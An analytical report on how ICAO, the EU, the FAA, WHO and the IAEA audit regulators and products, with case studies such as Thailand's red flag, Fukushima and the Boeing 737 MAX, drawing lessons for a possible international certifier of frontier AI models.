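A typical question is whether the authority checks an airline's training programme before certifying the airline. The auditor asks for evidence and marks the answer satisfactory or not satisfactory. A well-written manual is not enough if nobody has used it. ICAO reports that in 2026 it trained more than 110 auditors for a new set of questions on safety management, with exercises on distinguishing processes that officials apply from those that exist only on paper.

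After the visit, the state writes a plan to correct what the auditors found. When it reports enough progress, ICAO checks the evidence, either remotely or by sending a validation mission, and recalculates the score. In 2025 ICAO recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985, though the closed findings may come from other audits.

Many of the auditors are on loan, as in the nuclear missions, and many come from states that are themselves audited. Thirty-one states and the EU's aviation agency lent experts for short periods between 2022 and 2024, and a smaller group, including China and the United States, lent them for longer, according to ICAO (2025). ICAO also asks states how satisfied they were with its visits, and the rate for those years was 94%. That figure is hard to interpret, because states would presumably also be satisfied with an auditor who overlooked problems.

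### The score and the red flag

ICAO condenses the answers into an "effective implementation" score:

Effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Suppose 600 questions apply to a country and its authority gives satisfactory answers to 420. The score is 420 ÷ 600, or 70%. Questions that don't apply aren't counted, so a country that builds no aircraft loses no points on questions about approving aircraft designs.

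Every question carries the same weight. The score would be 70% whether all 180 unsatisfactory answers concerned incomplete records and outdated guidance, or one of them showed that officials certify airlines without checking whether the pilots have the right training. Fixing the pilot problem would raise the score by less than 0.2 points.

An overall score can also hide a weak area. In 2023 Nigeria scored about 70% overall but only 57.5% on aerodromes, where 53 answers were unsatisfactory, according to African Pilot (2026). After a validation mission in April 2026, its overall score rose to 91.45% and its preliminary score on aerodromes to 95.16%. ICAO's public viewer breaks results down by technical area, so a passenger flying to Lagos in 2023 who was concerned about aerodromes could have found that score if they knew where to look.

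The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO, up from 67.71% at the end of 2024. States did worst at resolving safety problems, averaging 57.14%, and scored about 63% on both surveillance and qualified staff. They do better at the other elements, which include passing laws and writing regulations. This may be because a country can copy another's aviation law in a few months but may need years to train inspectors and keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs at airlines.

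ICAO has a separate warning for the most serious gaps, the "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* defines it as an urgent deficiency that poses an immediate risk to civil aviation safety. ICAO first gives the state a short time to respond. If the state doesn't fix the problem, ICAO alerts the other members, and after about 90 days it publicly marks the country with what the press usually calls a "red flag". A country can have a red flag even if its score is respectable.

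At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018. ICAO declared one more in 2025, so at most ten were open at the end of that year.

### Who penalizes a country with poor oversight

Governments that control access to valuable airports impose the penalties for poor oversight, and the United States and the EU have the most developed systems for doing this.

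Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities whose airlines fly, or want to fly, to the United States. It sends its own team to check whether the authority meets ICAO's standards for licensing staff, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy. A country that passes is rated Category 1, and one that fails is rated Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US flights under closer inspection but may not add any. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under American flight numbers.

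Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. While travel was recovering from the pandemic, its airlines could not add US routes but their American competitors could. The prospect of new routes is also an incentive. The FAA recently completed a five-day audit of Kazakhstan, whose national airline, Air Astana, needs a Category 1 rating before it can start flights to the United States (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*).

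The EU goes further and bans airlines through its Air Safety List, which dates from 2006. After its 48th update, in June 2026, the list banned 154 airlines, according to Al Bayan's *تحديث أوروبي جديد لقائمة السلامة الجوية يشمل 154 شركة محظورة* (2026). Of these, 126 came from 16 countries where the EU considers national oversight too weak. The EU banned those 126 because it distrusted the authorities that had certified them, so an airline can be banned even if the EU has found no fault with it.

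Another 22 of the banned airlines hold Russian certificates. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft on its own register and let airlines fly them without valid airworthiness certificates from the countries where they had been registered. The EU objected that this breached international safety standards.

The June update to the EU Air Safety List removed all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines in recognition of improvements over twenty years, according to WAM's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). A survey published with the update found that only 12% of Europeans check the list before flying, though just 8% would book with an airline they knew was on it.

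American and European officials use ICAO's standards but don't automatically follow its findings. ICAO withdrew its significant safety concern about Nepal in 2017, yet the EU kept its ban on Nepal's airlines for years afterwards. Governments that control market access can therefore consider an international finding without being bound by it.

### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

Thailand went through almost every stage of this system. ICAO audited its Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015 and found a significant safety concern in how the department certified airlines. The department had too few qualified inspectors to supervise an industry that had grown rapidly with the spread of low-cost carriers, though no crash had prompted the finding.

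Foreign governments reacted before ICAO published the red flag. In late March 2015, Japan stopped Thai airlines from adding flights or changing the aircraft on existing flights, and South Korea took similar steps. NokScoot and Thai AirAsia X, two young low-cost airlines that planned to expand in those markets, had to cancel or postpone services. Passengers with tickets for the Thai new year holiday in April had to find other flights. ICAO published the red flag on 18 June, after Thailand failed to resolve the problem in time.

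The government then replaced the department with a new Civil Aviation Authority, which opened in October 2015 and brought in advisers from Britain's aviation regulator. The new authority first had to recruit and train inspectors, then redo the full certification of every Thai airline that flew abroad. Airlines without a new certificate by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. ICAO lifted the red flag the following month, and Japan and South Korea soon relaxed their restrictions.

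The United States and the EU reached different conclusions about Thailand. In December 2015 the FAA moved the country to Category 2, while the EU decided not to ban any Thai airline but kept the country under watch. Thailand regained Category 1 only in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had lifted its flag. The American downgrade did little immediate damage because Thai Airways had just ended its flights to Los Angeles, but it hindered any return to the United States.

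Thailand's case is good evidence that an international audit can lead to reform when it causes airlines to lose business. Thailand's aviation authority had been short of inspectors for years before 2015, and the government rebuilt it within months once airlines risked losing routes. But the case does not show that ICAO's finding would have worked alone. Japan and South Korea acted because Thai aircraft were landing at their airports, and Thailand depended heavily on tourists who arrived by air.

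### Why aviation reviews carry more weight

A government chooses whether and when to receive an IAEA mission, whereas ICAO's members have agreed that they are all subject to audit, though a state can still ask for a delay. In 2025, states postponed seven audit activities and ICAO completed about 20. ICAO names the states that ask for a postponement, which may deter a few requests, and its Council has urged states not to ask without a compelling reason.

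Aviation is also more open. Anyone can look up a country's results in ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*, and compare them with another country's or with the world average. ICAO's early assessments were confidential, and aviation chiefs agreed to public results only in 2006, seven years after USOAP began. Nuclear missions produce longer and often more thoughtful reports, but they give no common score, so a newspaper can't easily report that a regulator has fallen from 80% to 60%.

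The two systems differ most in what happens after a bad review. Airlines need permission to land abroad, so other countries can refuse entry to one that is poorly regulated. Governments have no similar permission to withhold from a poorly regulated reactor in another country, because it stays in place and its electricity is mostly used there. In this respect AI models resemble airliners more than reactors, because developers want customers in other countries. But a government can turn back an aircraft far more easily than it can keep out software, especially a model anyone can download.

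### What a good review leaves open

A high ICAO score means that a state gave satisfactory answers to questions about oversight, not that any given flight from that country is safe. Similarly, ICAO notes that finding a significant safety concern in a state does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in any particular airline, aircraft or airport. Many airlines keep higher standards than their regulators demand when insurers and foreign partners insist on it. A competent regulator can also miss a fault in an aircraft it has examined at length.

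Scores can also become outdated. ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to audit every member once. It focuses its audits where it thinks the risk is greatest and updates some scores through validation missions, but a country's score may still describe an authority whose best inspectors have since left. Serkan Simitcioglu, who helps run the programme, told the ICAO newsletter that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, though ICAO had not decided on any.

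The protocol questions also depend on sound technical work. When an auditor asks whether officials check pilots' training, everyone involved knows fairly well what adequate training looks like, thanks to decades of accidents and simulator research. Without a comparable understanding of alignment, an auditor might rate an AI regulator satisfactory for keeping good records of tests that did not work.

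## How the WHO assesses individual medicines

WHO's assessors evaluate the medicine itself, not the state that regulates it. In April 2026, for example, WHO (2026) prequalified the first malaria treatment developed for babies weighing two to five kilograms. Aid agencies could then buy it based on WHO's finding that it met international standards of quality, safety and efficacy.

The scheme began with vaccines in 1987, and WHO added medicines in 2001 in response to the HIV epidemic. Indian companies had begun to sell cheap copies of HIV drugs, and many countries that needed the copies could not check them. By the end of 2025, WHO had prequalified 759 medicines and active ingredients, 175 vaccines and 162 diagnostic tests, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

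### From invitation to listing

A manufacturer can submit a medicine only if WHO has named it in a published invitation. WHO chooses these medicines with its treatment guidelines and its list of essential medicines in mind. The manufacturer sends in a dossier on what the medicine contains, how the factory makes and tests it, and why the manufacturer believes it is safe and effective. WHO screens the dossier and rejects it if the product was not on the invitation or if the gaps are too serious to fix in a reasonable time.

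Two specialists then assess the medicine's quality and another two assess its safety and efficacy, according to WHO's *Assessment*. In each pair, one person writes a report and the other reviews it. They work in Geneva and at sessions in Copenhagen every two months. The assessors usually have questions, so the company sends more data and they write another report. This continues until they are satisfied.

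Most prequalified medicines are generics, copies of a drug that another company has already tested in patients. The assessors don't have to establish that the drug cures malaria, only that the copy delivers it to the body in the same way as the original. In a typical "bioequivalence" study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the copy on one occasion and the original on another. A laboratory measures how much of the drug is in their blood over the following hours. Analysts then compare the total exposure and the peak concentration:

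Ratio = (average for the copy ÷ average for the original) × 100

They also calculate a 90% confidence interval for each ratio, which shows how precisely the study measured it. The copy normally passes if both intervals lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A ratio of 96% with an interval from 90% to 102% would pass. The same ratio with an interval from 78% to 118% would fail, because the study would not have ruled out too large a difference.

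WHO also inspects the factories and, where necessary, the research firm that ran the study. A WHO inspector usually leads the team, with a co-inspector from a respected national regulator, according to WHO's *What We Do*. The company agrees to the plan in advance, sees the inspectors' CVs and has ten days to object to any inspector. But WHO wants the production line running during the visit, and the inspectors can depart from the plan to follow up on what they find in the records. They spend at most four days on site and see only a sample of the evidence.

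Visits to research firms help protect against invented data. In 2016 WHO issued a public warning about Semler, an Indian firm that ran bioequivalence studies, after inspections found evidence that it had manipulated blood samples. The US regulator told drug companies to repeat their Semler studies elsewhere. Assessors who had only read the dossiers might never have noticed the manipulation, because skillfully forged data look plausible.

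WHO assesses a generic medicine largely on the company's own data, though it also arranges some independent laboratory testing and keeps a list of approved laboratories. It is stricter about snake antivenoms, for which laboratories must analyse at least two batches and test whether they neutralize the venom.

When the assessors and inspectors are satisfied, WHO lists the medicine as made at the specified factories and publishes a summary of its assessment. Medicines prequalified in 2025 took a median of 473 days. WHO's own work took a median of 175 days, and WHO spent much of the remaining time waiting for manufacturers to answer questions.

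In its procedure for biological medicines such as insulin, WHO (2021) forbids companies to use a listing in their advertising and accepts no liability if a listed product injures someone. It also tells buyers to check for themselves whether the supplier is financially sound and can deliver the quantities they need.

### Changes, warnings and removal

A manufacturer that wants to buy an ingredient from a new supplier or alter a production step must notify WHO, and needs its approval for the more important changes. WHO reviewed more than 500 changes to medicines and ingredients in 2025, and gave a first response to every major change to a finished medicine within its 90-day target. The manufacturer must also resubmit its data for requalification every five years, or sooner if WHO asks. WHO requalified 75 products in 2025.

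WHO can send a company a notice of concern if an inspection goes badly, or if the company refuses an inspection or does not respond to the findings within 30 days. WHO publishes the notice at once if it finds falsified data or an immediate danger to health. The company can appeal to WHO's inspection team, which has 15 days to reply, and then to the head of the department. The process does not include an outside court or tribunal.

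If a problem is serious, WHO can suspend a product, stop the use of a factory or have batches recalled. It lifts a warning only after verifying that the company has corrected the fault, and then inspects more often for a while. For example, it withdrew a notice against the Bombay Bioresearch Center, an Indian research firm, after corrective actions and a further inspection.

### Who does the work and who pays

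WHO gets much of its expertise from outside the organization. Its group for assessing finished medicines has 31 experts from 20 countries, including Brazil, Canada, China, Ethiopia and Germany. In recent sessions, 67% of assessors came from low- and middle-income countries. National regulators also send staff on fellowships, and 79 people from 22 countries have taken part since 2006. The regulators benefit because their staff learn from more experienced assessors. For example, an assessor from Zambia might spend a week in Copenhagen working beside an experienced Canadian.

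WHO can borrow experts because thousands of people already assess medicines for a living. When it advertised for more in 2025, it received over 600 applications. An AI certifier would recruit from a much smaller field, and many of the best-qualified people in that field work for the companies the certifier would assess.

Applications for medicines were free until September 2013, when WHO began charging up to $8,000 but exempted first-time applicants, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO now charging fees for drug prequalification, raising access fears* (2013). Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, feared that the fees would deter small manufacturers in developing countries. At the time, the medicines programme depended on two donors, the Gates Foundation and Unitaid, a UN-hosted fund for new health products. In 2017 WHO introduced a broader system with annual fees for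 each listed product. RAPS's *WHO to Add $20M in Industry Fees* reported that the fees were expected to raise about $20 million a year, roughly half of running costs.

Manufacturers have actually paid less, about $16 million a year for a total of $144 million since 2017, and some have paid late or not at all. WHO plans a new system from January 2028 that would recover more of its costs. Current fees are modest. In 2026, a full assessment of a medical device costs $18,700 and the annual charge is $4,400, according to WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees*.

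The annual charge gives WHO a small financial reason to keep a product on the list. The Global Fund and Gavi, which pay for medicines and vaccines in poorer countries, also contribute to WHO's regulatory work, and they want products that are cheap and available soon as well as safe. But a bad batch would harm the patients these donors are trying to help, so they have good reason to want honest assessments. An AI certifier funded mainly by fees from three or four developers would be in a more awkward position, because losing one of them could cost it a large part of its budget.

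### Relying on other regulators

When a regulator it trusts has already approved a medicine, WHO mainly checks that the company is submitting the identical product and doesn't repeat all the work. For years it trusted the authorities it classed as "stringent", which were those of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other rich countries. WHO is replacing this category with a list of authorities whose performance it has evaluated itself. The list had 41 members in 38 countries at the end of 2025. Indonesia joined that year, along with Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan.

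The short route is much faster. WHO used it to prequalify the first lenacapavir products, which prevent HIV infection, in 36 days. For vaccines, WHO always relies partly on another regulator. According to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, a vaccine is eligible for prequalification only if the country where it is made has authorized it and the responsible regulator is on WHO's list, so a company cannot use WHO to bypass a weak or reluctant regulator at home.

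National regulators can in turn reuse WHO's work. Under the collaborative registration procedure, WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports, and the national regulator then makes its own decision, ideally within 90 days. The procedure led to 198 registrations in 2025, bringing the total to 1,712, but only 53% of the prequalified products registered this way met the 90-day target. Regulators can be much faster when they act on a trusted authority's assessment. Zambia approved lenacapavir in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18.

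An AI certifier could share its reports in the same way, and countries without their own testers would probably welcome them. But if the first assessor overlooks a fault, forty countries may approve the product without checking for it themselves. Medicine regulators accept this risk because the original assessments are usually sound.

### Emergency Use Listing

In an outbreak, WHO can list a product that it has not prequalified and no trusted regulator has licensed. Under this procedure, the Emergency Use Listing, WHO judges whether the likely benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far. WHO used it for Ebola tests in 2014, Covid-19 vaccines and tests from 2020, and mpox products in 2024. WHO expects the manufacturer to continue its studies and later apply for prequalification.

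A new oral polio vaccine was the first to move from emergency listing to prequalification. Health workers began using it under the listing in March 2021, and WHO prequalified it in December 2023. Health workers have given about 1.3 billion doses in 41 countries. Over 70 manufacturers expressed interest in emergency listing for mpox diagnostic tests, but by November 2025 WHO had received only 16 dossiers and listed 12 tests.

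The emergency procedure is a useful precedent for acting on incomplete evidence, but its reasoning does not transfer easily to frontier AI. During an Ebola outbreak, patients may die because they have no test, so the harm of waiting is obvious. A developer could claim that delaying a new model also leads to deaths, perhaps by slowing medical research, but the benefit of releasing it sooner is much harder to estimate, and so is the harm that a misaligned model might do.

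### Why manufacturers apply

WHO's decisions have force because large buyers rely on them. The Global Fund generally lets countries spend its grants on medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria only if WHO has prequalified them or a stringent regulator has approved them. If too few products qualify, a WHO expert panel can clear others for a limited time. UNICEF buys vaccines for Gavi and for many governments, and normally requires WHO prequalification or a WHO emergency listing. Médecins Sans Frontières told Intellectual Property Watch that it also looks for WHO prequalification or a stringent regulator's approval "wherever possible".

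This makes WHO's list most valuable to companies without US or EU approval, such as many generic manufacturers in India and China. According to WHO, over 40% of prequalified medicines and half of prequalified vaccines come from manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries. An Indian company that makes HIV tablets mainly for aid programmes in Africa could lose most of its customers for that product if it turned away a WHO inspector.

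Outside assessments in 2019 and 2023 estimated that prequalification had enabled donors to spend about $3.5 billion on safe and effective products. Vaccines make up nearly half of the donor purchases that depend on the programme. Many governments also consult WHO's list of prequalified products when they spend their own money, so the list influences more than donor purchases. The market it influences is still a small part of the world's medicine trade, and a company that sells heart drugs only to American hospitals has no reason to seek prequalification.

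### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States was WHO's largest funder until President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Other governments were cutting foreign aid at the same time, and in May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO originally proposed. They also agreed to raise their own membership dues by 20%.

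The department that runs prequalification lost 35 experienced staff, merged teams and gave up some of its work on quality management. According to Health Policy Watch, an outside review during the pandemic had already found that staff had limited capacity "to perform even essential duties" and also had to manage many small grants.

In 2025, WHO prequalified 32 medicines, down from 48 the year before and short of its target of 40. But it carried out 186 inspections, up from 152, and approved a record number of diagnostic tests. A larger share of medicines also met the target times for a decision. WHO gave a first response within 90 days to only 27% of the changes that vaccine manufacturers reported, against a target of 80%. Staff losses may explain some of the shortfalls, but the number of products listed also depends on what companies submit, and one year is too short to judge the full effect.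 Fees and private donors also protected the programme from some of the damage.

The American decisions could weaken prequalification in less direct ways. Trump's order recalled US officials who were working with WHO, and any certifier that borrows experts from governments could lose them in the same way. The United States has also been a leading donor to the Global Fund and Gavi. If those two organizations have less to spend, a place on WHO's list will be worth less to manufacturers, even if the assessments are as good as before.

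### What an AI developer would have to share with a drug company

WHO's method depends on a settled test of quality. Assessors from Brazil and Ghana who read the same bioequivalence study will usually agree on whether the generic passed. A frontier model has no approved original to compare it with, and there is no accepted range of results that would count as aligned. Inspectors could still check whether a developer kept honest records and followed its own safety procedures. In a drug factory, such checks are good evidence of the tablets' quality because chemists know which production errors spoil a medicine, but AI researchers lack comparable knowledge about training.

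The method also needs a product that stays the same after approval. An AI developer could meet this condition better than a drug company if it chose to, because copies of a model's weights can be identical, while batches of tablets always differ slightly. A certifier could confirm that the copies match with a digital fingerprint of the file. But developers often retrain their models. They also change the instructions and tools that a model works with, which can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Developers would have to accept review of such changes and wait for the result. If the review took 473 days, as WHO's usually does, the developer would probably have replaced the model before it finished.

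Finally, the maker has to depend on the buyer, and frontier developers have too many customers to depend on one. Governments could limit their own purchases to certified models, but a developer that disliked the certifier's verdict could still sell to everyone else.

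## What accidents, disputed approvals and statistics show

A review can follow its procedure and still miss a fault that later kills people. The IAEA's hardest test came in Japan, where its team examined the nuclear regulator less than four years before three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. For aviation the test was the Boeing 737 MAX, and for WHO it was a few medicines that it delisted, suspended or never approved. These cases attract attention because something went wrong, so figures on accidents and failed drug tests are a useful check on conclusions drawn from them.

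### Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007, ten senior officials from nine countries, led by the head of France's nuclear regulator, spent six days in Japan with IAEA staff reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's nuclear power stations. Since a government reorganization in 2001, NISA had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. The government intended parts of that reorganization to strengthen safety after an accident at a fuel plant killed two workers in 1999.

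The IAEA's standard required a regulator to be effectively independent of anyone who promotes nuclear power. Its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) found that Japan's regulator, NISA, complied. The reviewers noted that Japanese law told the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, and only suggested that legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly. This was much milder than the IAEA's call after the accident for independence "in all circumstances", although The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that the advice was the same. A minister who read the 2007 wording could reasonably have concluded that nothing needed to change.

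The team was more useful on severe accidents. It observed that power companies were preparing for them voluntarily, and suggested that NISA develop a systematic approach to accidents worse than a plant's design allows for. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published by the IAEA in 2015, reports that "no effective action was taken". Fukushima Daiichi's emergency procedures still assumed that every reactor could draw power from its own supply or a neighbour's, and that batteries would keep the instruments working. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out both the power supply and the batteries at three of the six reactors. If NISA had followed the suggestion, it would have had good reason to ask about such a blackout, though nobody can say whether the plant would have been ready in time.

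NISA neglected other advice too. According to AP's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said that the 2007 team had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan never acted on them. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan pointed out that the government did not ask for the usual follow-up mission either.

The reviewers had not come to check whether the sea wall was high enough. In 2002 a government earthquake research body had warned that a tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. The council that planned for disasters left such an earthquake out of its plans because none had been recorded in that area. The plant's owner, TEPCO, put the yearly probability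 of a tsunami above the design level at about 1 in 10,000 and judged the risk low. A foreign team that spends a week comparing laws with standards is unlikely to hear about a dispute among seismologists.

After the accident, Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which criticized NISA much more harshly than the IAEA had. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) reports that the commission blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". For example, NISA had told power companies in 2006 to recheck their plants against earthquakes and report by 2009. TEPCO submitted incomplete interim reports and privately decided to postpone the final ones until 2016. By March 2011 it had done none of the resulting work on the three reactors that melted down, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

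The IAEA also changed its mind about NISA. Its 2015 accident report states that "in retrospect" the regulator plainly lacked the legal independence it needed. Hindsight makes this easier to see, but some of the evidence was available in 2007, including TEPCO's falsification of safety records, which had become public in 2002. NucNet's *Japan thought major nuclear accident was simply unthinkable, says IAEA Fukushima report* reports that the IAEA's director general added that Japan's regulators had never challenged the belief that such an accident was "simply unthinkable".

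The accident led Japan to replace NISA in 2012 with a regulator outside the ministry, a change the 2007 mission had not really tried to bring about. An IAEA team later found that the new regulator had demonstrated independence but needed more technical competence (IAEA, 2016).

### The Vienna Declaration

The Convention on Nuclear Safety had not prevented any of this, and in December 2013 Switzerland proposed to tighten it. Its amendment would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Under the amendment, these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants". This clause would have been the most expensive to meet, because many of the world's reactors were several decades old.

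Two-thirds of the states voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. The conference met on 9 February 2015 and worked by consensus, so a few opponents could block it. Its president, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, had already concluded from months of talks that consensus was impossible. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary of the conference, the parties unanimously adopted a political statement instead, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

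Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* names the United States and Russia as the most important opponents of the Swiss amendment. A senior American official argued that ratifying an amendment would have distracted governments, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, thought that some governments could not have got an amendment through their parliaments and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants. Grossi objected that a split would create a two-tier system. He had a point, since the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. But a stricter rule for some reactors might still have been better than no stricter rule at all.

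The declaration sets out principles to guide governments "as appropriate". It calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and for improvements that are reasonably practicable or achievable. This adds little to the Convention, which has required reasonably practicable improvements at older plants since the 1990s. But the declaration also required every government to describe its planned improvements in its next report to the other parties, which gave reviewers specific plans to ask about.

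Wanner seems to have had mixed views of the result. He told Bloomberg that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but called the result a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own agency, ENSI. The declaration kept most of the Swiss objectives but did not make them legally binding. If the states with the most reactors would not accept a binding rule four years after Fukushima, governments that host leading AI developers may not accept one after an AI accident either.

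Since September 2022 the IAEA has also kept experts at Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. They report on shelling, lost power lines and other conditions the occupiers let them see, but they have no authority to order a repair or a shutdown.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed the way the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Two MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from a single sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS.

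The FAA had certified the design in 2017. Like other regulators, it lacks the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to check compliance on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft intimately, but the FAA has to keep the riskiest decisions for its own staff, so it must be able to identify them.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA invited foreign regulators to examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. Experts from nine other aviation authorities, including those of the EU, China, Brazil and Indonesia, worked with experts from the FAA and NASA, according to Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall System* (2019). Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came out that October.

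The panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA therefore could not properly judge Boeing's plan for certifying MCAS, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees working for the FAA. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Engineers could approve each part without anyone checking what would happen if the sensor failed and the software kept pushing the nose down.

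While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis sent to the FAA still gave the smaller figure. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA training specialists about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. More specialists might have helped the FAA, but they would also have needed accurate information.

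The panel's members did not have to agree on the findings, so readers of its report cannot tell whether all of them or only a few supported a given criticism, as Claims Journal points out. But requiring consensus would have let the FAA's own representatives weaken the report.

Other countries had relied on the American certificate. When Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, validates an American design, it normally concentrates on new or unusual features and leaves the rest to the FAA. Boeing had not presented MCAS as new or unusual. An FAA error could therefore spread to dozens of other countries even though their officials had followed the rules.

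The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the tail began to move by itself, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The next month, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

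After the second crash, governments grounded the MAX one by one:

- On 11 March 2019 China became the first country to order its airlines to stop flying it, and Indonesia followed that day. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy.
- On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and then EASA suspended flights.
- On 13 March Canada closed its airspace to the MAX, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity between the two crashes. The United States grounded it a few hours later.

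Each government grounded the aircraft under its authority over its own airlines and airspace. ICAO made none of these decisions, and the Chicago Convention gives it no power to ground an aircraft type. Most governments acted on suspicion, before investigators had read the flight recorders. The state that had certified the aircraft and knew most about it was the last major aviation power to act.

The crashes also damaged the FAA's long-established primacy, as AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* calls it. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA waited until January 2021, after its own review and test flights, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

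An AI certifier with few specialists would be tempted to let developers' employees do much of the testing, as the FAA did. The order of the groundings is more encouraging, because it shows that governments that neither make nor certify a product can still stop its use on their territory within two days, if the product is as easy to find as an airliner.

### HIV drugs, Sputnik V and Covaxin

WHO's first serious embarrassment came in 2004, when it removed HIV drugs made by two Indian companies from its list of prequalified medicines. It removed two of Cipla's in May and three of Ranbaxy's in August. Inspectors had found that the laboratories hired to compare the generics with the original drugs lacked proper records to support their results. In November, Ranbaxy and a third company, Hetero, withdrew more HIV drugs themselves.

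WHO had listed these medicines on evidence that turned out to be unreliable. It had no proof that the tablets themselves were bad, and it advised patients to continue their treatment because stopping HIV drugs is dangerous. Cipla's two drugs returned to the list before the end of the year.

WHO's inspectors had found Ranbaxy's problem at the laboratories, but not its full extent. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, gave American investigators evidence that the company had falsified data on many products over several years. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

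WHO never added Russia's Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, to its emergency list. The vaccine's backers applied in October 2020, and a trial published in *The Lancet* the following February reported 91.6% efficacy. In mid-2021, WHO inspectors found faults at a plant in Ufa that filled vials, and had doubts about how it kept them sterile. WHO also waited for further data and legal agreements from the Russian side. It planned more inspections for March 2022 but postponed them after the invasion of Ukraine, when sanctions and flight restrictions made travel to Russia difficult.

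By then about 70 countries had authorized the vaccine. WHO had withheld its approval because it had not seen enough evidence, as a certifier should, but this did not stop governments that needed vaccine quickly or had political reasons to buy from Russia. A WHO listing would have mattered mainly for sales through UN agencies and for travellers whose destinations accepted only WHO-listed vaccines.

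WHO gave Covaxin, made by India's Bharat Biotech, an emergency listing on 3 November 2021. It inspected the factory in March 2022 and found shortcomings in manufacturing practices there. On 2 April WHO announced it was suspending supply through UN agencies and recommended that countries take whatever action they thought appropriate. It added that its data still showed the vaccine to be safe and effective. Bharat Biotech agreed to fix the problems and stopped production for export, while India continued to use the vaccine.

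The Covaxin suspension came five months after the listing. That's fast for an international organization, though health workers could have given many doses in that time. WHO could act because it had the right to inspect after listing the vaccine.

### Audit scores and air accidents

ICAO has published simple comparisons between groups of countries, in which those with higher audit scores generally have fewer accidents per flight. No study appears to have isolated the effect of the audits. Countries with high scores also tend to be richer, with newer aircraft, better radar and longer runways, all of which prevent accidents whether or not anyone audits the regulator.

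Accidents are also too rare to say much about a single country. ICAO counted 2.56 accidents per million departures worldwide in 2024. For a country with 50,000 departures a year and an average safety record:

Expected accidents per year = 50,000 × 2.56 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.13

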